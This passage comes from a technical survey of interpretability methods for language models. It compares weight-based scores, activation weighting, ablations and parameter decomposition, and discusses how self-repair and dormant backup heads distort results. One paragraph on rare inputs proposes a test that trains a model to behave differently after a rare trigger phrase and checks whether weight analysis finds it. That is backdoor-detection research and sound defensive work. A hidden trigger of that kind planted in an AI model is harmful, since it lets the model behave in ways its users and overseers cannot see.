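where $o_m$ is what upstream component $m$ wrote at position $i$, and $u_k$, $\sigma_k$ and $v_k$ come from the decomposition of the head's QK matrix. Each combination of a component and a direction is a possible signal. The method removes the signals that contribute most to the head's attention until the attention weight falls below a threshold, then moves on to the components that sent them. The removal is only a calculation on one head's input, so no later layer recomputes and self-repair can't affect the result.

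The weights contain all the directions a signal could use, but which ones carry a signal depends on the prompt. Most signals used a single direction. The circuits fell into distinct clusters that depended on the format of the prompt, mainly the order of the two names in GPT-2 small and smaller changes in wording in Pythia. The same heads received different signals in different clusters, which corresponded to different ways of identifying the right name.

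Franco and colleagues then compared prompts in four languages. The models largely reused the same components, but the signals between them were often specific to one language, and the circuits for related languages were more alike. Weight-based findings about whole heads may therefore generalise across prompts better than findings about single directions. A list of a head's QK directions would include those for all four languages, but the weights alone would not show which ones the head uses on an English prompt.

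This evidence is somewhat limited because the experiments cover one artificial task in detail, and the method explains attention rather than everything that contributes to the answer. But much of the evidence on self-repair comes from the same task. If the circuit depends on the order of the names, which backups are available may depend on it too, and a result from a single template, like Gong and colleagues' joint ablations, may not hold for another template.

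### Rare inputs

Ignoring the input distribution also has an advantage, at least in principle. Any dataset is finite and leaves out some inputs that a model will eventually receive. A channel's gain doesn't depend on whether the dataset contains an input that uses it, while energy in use is an average over the inputs in the dataset.

Suppose that, for the earlier matrix with gains of 3 and 1, one input in 100,000 has a value of 5 along the first direction. This raises the average squared size of the input there from 0.01 to about 0.01025, and the channel's energy in use from 0.09 to about 0.092, a change too small to notice. Yet on that one input the channel writes 15, while the second channel typically writes about 2. A test set of 1,000 inputs would miss such an input 99% of the time, but the gain of 3 can be read directly from the weights.

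Compression experiments support the first half of this argument, that relying on a particular dataset is risky. The compression method SVD-LLM was calibrated on samples from WikiText-2. With 60% of LLaMA-7B's parameters removed, perplexity was 7 times that of the intact model on WikiText-2, but 34 times on C4 and 37 times on PTB, which is mostly newspaper text.

In *Different Prompts, Different Ranks*, Zhu, Mi and colleagues (2026) measured how much each direction of one attention output matrix in LLaMA-7B mattered on different datasets. The strongest directions mattered on all of them, while the importance of the weaker ones depended heavily on the dataset. Encyclopaedia text relied mostly on the top directions, and mathematical word problems on a different and more scattered set. Compressing the model with samples from one dataset therefore deleted directions that mattered for another.

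The same thing happened within a single dataset, WikiText-2. Compression raised perplexity by a similar amount on most passages but sharply on a few, even though the intact model's perplexity on those few was not unusually high. An average over the dataset would hide these failures. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained a small router on varied web text to choose directions separately for each prompt. This improved average accuracy by up to 10% when they removed 60% of the parameters.

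Plain SVD, which uses no samples and so can't be biased towards any, did far worse on every dataset. With 60% of the parameters removed, its perplexity on C4 was about 107,000, against 247 for SVD-LLM. Choosing directions by their gains alone didn't protect the ones that mattered for unfamiliar text. Zhu and colleagues got better results by using more varied data.

A better example of the benefit is the small network of Gross and colleagues that finds the largest of four numbers. Its weights show that it has trouble with numbers below about 7. A test of 1,000 random sequences has an 87% chance of including none made up entirely of such numbers, so it could easily miss the weakness. But this network has about 17 million possible inputs, and a computer can check them all. Language models, where the advantage would matter most, have far too many possible inputs for that.

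For language models, direct evidence of the benefit is hard to find. A convincing test would train a model to behave differently after some rare phrase and then rank its components twice, once from the weights alone and once with data that never contains the phrase. If the weight-only ranking placed the responsible components much higher, it would have found something that could not be found from the data. The test would also need to count false alarms, because a ranking by gain would flag the toy model's unused head C equally prominently whether its input signal were rare or impossible.

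## Designs that combine weights with data

Adding data is the obvious way to fix a score that ignores which inputs occur. Compensation doesn't affect methods that only combine the weights with activations recorded in an ordinary run, but it can affect methods that change part of the model and run the rest again.

### Directions weighted by recorded activations

The simplest combined score replaces each direction's gain with its energy in use, which requires only the second moments of the inputs. Researchers can also weight directions one prompt at a time, as Franco and Crovella (2024) did for attention in GPT-2 small in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*. They ran the intact model once on each of 256 two-name prompts and split each attention score into one term per singular direction of the QK matrix. Each term combines the direction's gain with the activations at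 both positions. They treated the largest set of terms with a sum of zero or less as noise. If the terms are 5, 3, 0.5, −0.2 and −0.6, the last three sum to −0.3 and count as noise, leaving the first two. Of the 64 directions, typically 20 or fewer remained, and often only two or three. They then measured how much each earlier head had written along those directions.

Franco and Crovella point out that a single forward pass avoids the self-repair that can follow patching. A later method by Franco and colleagues traces circuits one prompt at a time. It uses attention weights after the softmax, so a signal counts only if it raises one position's score relative to the others. Its two-name circuits averaged 154 connections in GPT-2 small and 215 in Gemma-2 2B, compared with 639 and 7,086 for an earlier version that used the scores before the softmax. Removing some of the traced signals from the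 running model often changed task performance measurably. Later layers could compensate for these removals, though not during the tracing itself.

Neither method is designed to find dormant backups. Franco and colleagues start each trace from the components with a direct effect on the answer, so a head that writes almost nothing may never enter the circuit. The name movers keep some of the backups dormant by lowering the backups' attention to the name, but Franco and Crovella's rule discards the directions that lower an attention score. Both methods avoid compensation but would not help much in predicting it.

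Researchers can also weight effective rank by data. *AttSVD* (2026) describes a method for compressing the keys and values a model stores for earlier tokens. The method weights the keys by the covariance of the prompt's queries and the values by the attention each token receives, then computes the effective rank of the weighted keys and of the weighted values. The result indicates how many directions a head uses for that prompt. If the head's weight matrices have a much higher effective rank, the prompt probably leaves some of the head's capacity unused.

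### Tiled SVD

In *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, Manvi and Tajreen (2026) tested whether a model writes most along the singular directions of a whole weight matrix. They cut the weight matrices of Gemma-2 2B into blocks of neighbouring input columns, usually 512 per block, decomposed each block separately and kept its two strongest directions. They then ran the intact model on 16,384 tokens from WikiText-2 and scored each direction by the share of the matrix's output energy along it, minus the share along a random direction. Compensation can't affect this score because they removed nothing from the model.

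The tiled directions scored much higher than the same number of directions from the whole matrix. They averaged 0.383 against 0.102 for the attention output matrix in layer 18, and 0.122 against 0.015 for the MLP output matrix in layer 12. Manvi and Tajreen conclude that a single decomposition summarises a matrix poorly.

These averages are misleading, however. Directions from a single SVD are perpendicular, so their shares of the energy can't sum to more than 1. At the default settings, the attention output matrix has four blocks and therefore eight directions, so the average for the whole-matrix SVD can't exceed 0.125. An average of 0.102 means that these eight directions together carried about 80% of the output energy, so ranking by gain did rather well on this matrix. Directions from different blocks can nearly coincide, and they must overlap heavily to average 0.383, which means the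 same energy is counted several times.

The matrices that feed the MLP neurons and the value matrices of the attention layers failed the test in their raw form. They passed after Manvi and Tajreen multiplied the first kind by the average activations of the MLP's gates and replaced the second with a regression from inputs to attention-weighted values. The versions that passed therefore partly summarized data. All 182 matrices eventually passed, but this total is weak evidence because the software tried several tile sizes and kept the best passing result.

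In a separate check, Manvi and Tajreen added directions to the residual stream, reran the model, and compared the change in the logits with the change that the unembedding predicts. For MLP outputs, the rank correlation was close to zero in the first six layers and 0.91 in the last. No attention or MLP layer follows the last one, so little can alter the effect of an addition there. The low correlation in the early layers could mean that later layers counteracted the addition or that they used it for something else.

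### Removing many parts at once

Other methods look for a small set of parts that can reproduce the model's answer without the rest. They have to rerun a changed model, and removing many parts at once only partly protects against compensation.

In the three-head toy model, head A writes the answer and head B replaces 80% of it if A is removed. Removing A alone therefore lowers the logit by only 0.2. Keeping only A leaves the logit at 1, without help from B, which has also been removed. A test that keeps only a small set of heads therefore excludes help from backups outside the set, but not from backups inside it. Keeping only B gives a logit of 0.8, so B seems to explain most of the answer, although it writes nothing in the intact model.

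Ahmad, Joshi and Modi ran such a search over the singular directions of GPT-2 small. They gave every direction in the attention and MLP matrices a mask $m_k$ between 0 and 1. For the OV and MLP matrices, the masked output is

$$\sum_k \sigma_k\,u_k\; v_k \cdot \big(m_k x + (1-m_k)\,x'\big)$$

where $x$ is the current input to the matrix and $x'$ is the input recorded on an altered prompt with a different answer. A mask of 0 is therefore a resample ablation of one direction. For the QK matrices, the mask simply scales the gain. Training adjusts all the masks together to keep the model's predictions close to the original ones while making the masks as small as possible.

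In the two-name task, training removed 91% of the directions, and the masked model still gave the same answer as the intact model 77% of the time. When the task was choosing a pronoun's gender, training removed 97% of the directions and the answers matched 86% of the time. On a number-comparison task, it removed 95% and the answers matched only 33% of the time. The directions that training kept preserved the model's predictions much better than those with the largest gains, which is further evidence against ranking by gain alone.

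Later layers recompute under every setting of the masks, so training can exploit their responses. The backup name movers ended up with high mask values. This may be because they modestly support the right name in the intact model, or because they took over from name-mover directions that the masks had weakened. The mask values alone don't distinguish these explanations, but comparing each backup's direct effect in the intact and masked models could help.

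The masks also can't rotate the directions, as Ahmad, Joshi and Modi acknowledge, so one mask may control a mixture of needed and unneeded features.

### Sparse weight decomposition

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a weight matrix as the product of two sparse matrices, $W \approx AB$. Their units are the intermediate coordinates, each of which reads from a few entries of the input and writes to a few entries of the output. The factors can be fitted to the weights alone, or to recorded activations $h$ by minimising the average of $\lVert hW - hAB \rVert^2$.

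Comparing the two versions isolates what the data contribute. When both factors together had a quarter as many nonzero entries as the original matrix, the weight-only version was closer to that matrix, with a relative error of 0.366 against 0.415. But the version fitted to activations preserved the model's predictions better, because its errors were in directions that rarely occur in the activations.

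To find a circuit, Yan and colleagues rank the units by a gradient-based score and run two tests. The first test keeps the top units and sets the rest to their average activations, and the second sets only the top units to their averages. Most experiments replace a single MLP matrix, in models of up to 27 billion parameters, and leave everything else intact, so later layers can compensate in both tests. Compensation would make a small set of units look more sufficient than it is in the first test and less necessary than it is in the second.

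Yan and colleagues also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small. Keeping only a few units throughout the model prevents backups outside the circuit from contributing. Removing the circuit leaves those backups running, so self-repair can still distort that test. The full replacement lost much of the model's accuracy until they retrained its nonzero entries, which lowered the loss from 3.90 to 3.44. The units then belong to a retrained model, whose redundancy may differ from the original's.

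One of their experiments avoids this problem by measuring the effect of a removal in the same head's attention, which later layers cannot change. Removing a single query unit shifted one head's attention sharply towards the first token, and the largest change in any attention weight was 0.775.

### Parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition learns the parts instead of taking them from an SVD. In its current form, it writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parts:

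$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

Each part reads along $V_c$ and writes along $U_c$. The parts don't have to be perpendicular, and they can outnumber the matrix's rows. Training optimizes the parts to add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed on any one input.

Braun and colleagues introduced the attribution-based version in 2025. Each of its parts was as large as the whole model, so it needed a lot of computing resources. The stochastic version, from the same year, switched to rank-one parts, but both versions were mainly for toy models. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

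A second network predicts the importance $g_c$ of each part at each token, between 0 and 1. Training then chooses a mask $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1, replaces $W$ with $\sum_c m_c U_c V_c^\top$, and penalises any change in the model's output. A part with importance 1 therefore always stays fully on, while a part with importance 0 can have any mask from 0 to 1. The stochastic version draws the masks at random, and the 2026 version also searches for the masks that change the output most.

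Requiring the output to stay the same under every combination of removals gives some protection against overlooking parts that oppose one another in the intact model. The masks over singular directions lack this protection because they remove all the unneeded parts together. If one part adds 1 to a logit and another subtracts 1, removing both changes nothing, so a single mask could discard both even though each affects the answer. The stricter rule marks both as important.

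Bushnaq and colleagues allowed for 38,912 parts, of which training used about 10,000, with an average of 205 at each token position. Under random masks, the loss was 2.84, compared with 2.71 for the original model. When they searched for the most harmful masks, the average KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. Masking some combinations of supposedly unneeded parts can therefore wreck the output. Bushnaq and colleagues would like more robustness, but not complete robustness, because a search for harmful masks can exploit random interference from unused parts.

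The learned parts also usually spanned several heads. In the model's second attention layer, one query part and one key part together directed attention to recent tokens in several heads, and removing the query part reduced this attention across the layer. If only one of those heads were ablated, the others would still attend to recent tokens, so a low ablation score for that head wouldn't mean that other components had responded to the ablation. Bushnaq and colleagues could calculate from the weights how strongly a query part and a key part interact. But to tell whether the pair raises or lowers attention, they also needed the usual sign of each part's activation, which comes from data.

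### Backups in a parameter decomposition

Later layers recompute in every masked run, and the stricter rule doesn't solve the problem of dormant backups, because the important parts always stay on. In the toy model, suppose A has an importance of 1 and B an importance of 0. B writes nothing while A is present, so the logit is 1 whatever the mask on B, and B looks as useless as C. If the two importances are swapped, the logit stays between 0.8 and 1. If B could replace A completely, the logit would always be 1, and training would not favor A, the head that writes the answer, over B.

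Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, raise this concern about every current form of parameter decomposition and cite the hydra effect as a reason for it. They trained a small model to copy a number while randomly switching off one of its two attention layers, so that each layer learned to do the copying on its own. The decomposition then missed many of the attention parts.

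To look for missing backups in language models, Vigouroux and Sharkey removed each part twice, once from the full model and once from a reduced model containing only the parts marked as important. If the removal does little harm in the full model but noticeable harm in the reduced one, something outside the reduced model was probably compensating. Conditional co-ablation makes a similar comparison between heads. Vigouroux and Sharkey found preliminary signs of missing backups in a decomposition for CSS, the language that styles web pages, but none for two short Python completions, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". Their test works only where compensation is almost complete, so it could easily miss partial backups.

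Their method decomposes only the parts that process chosen inputs, but it also trains on general text. When they left out the general text, the parts still reproduced the chosen completions, but removing those parts damaged the model's predictions on unrelated text. This happened because the narrow data did not constrain the parts along directions that never occurred in it. With general text included, removing the parts specific to one of the two Python completions suppressed that completion and changed almost nothing else. The later layers still ran after this removal but did not restore the completion, so any compensation was weak.

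On one prompt, the four-layer model gives a closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues lowered this to 0.158 by removing one MLP part, to 0.243 by removing another, and to 0.046 by removing both. In log-odds, the separate losses add up to 3.19, close to the joint loss of 3.22. The two parts therefore don't seem to compensate for each other's removal, though this is only one prompt.

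### Comparing the approaches

In the table, unused capacity is something that the weights could do but that the inputs never call for.

| Approach | Needs inputs | Reruns a changed model | Detects dormant backups | Detects unused capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | Yes | Yes | No | No, it shows only a lack of effect |
| Joint ablation | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it also removes the parts they back up | No, it shows only a lack of effect |
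| Direct effect on an intact run | Yes | No | No | No, it shows only inactivity |
| Static weights | No | No | Sometimes, if the analyst knows which parts they might back up | Shows the capacity, but not whether the model uses it |
| Activation-weighted weights | Yes | No | No, unless the analyst also traces the connections | Yes, for the inputs tested, but it may include backups |
| Masked decomposition | Yes | Yes | Not reliably | Partly, since parts that seem unneeded may be backups |

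The toy model explains the entries for activation-weighted weights. B and C both write nothing in the intact model, so both have an energy in use of 0. Weighting by activations correctly classifies C as unused, but it also classifies B, the backup, as unused.
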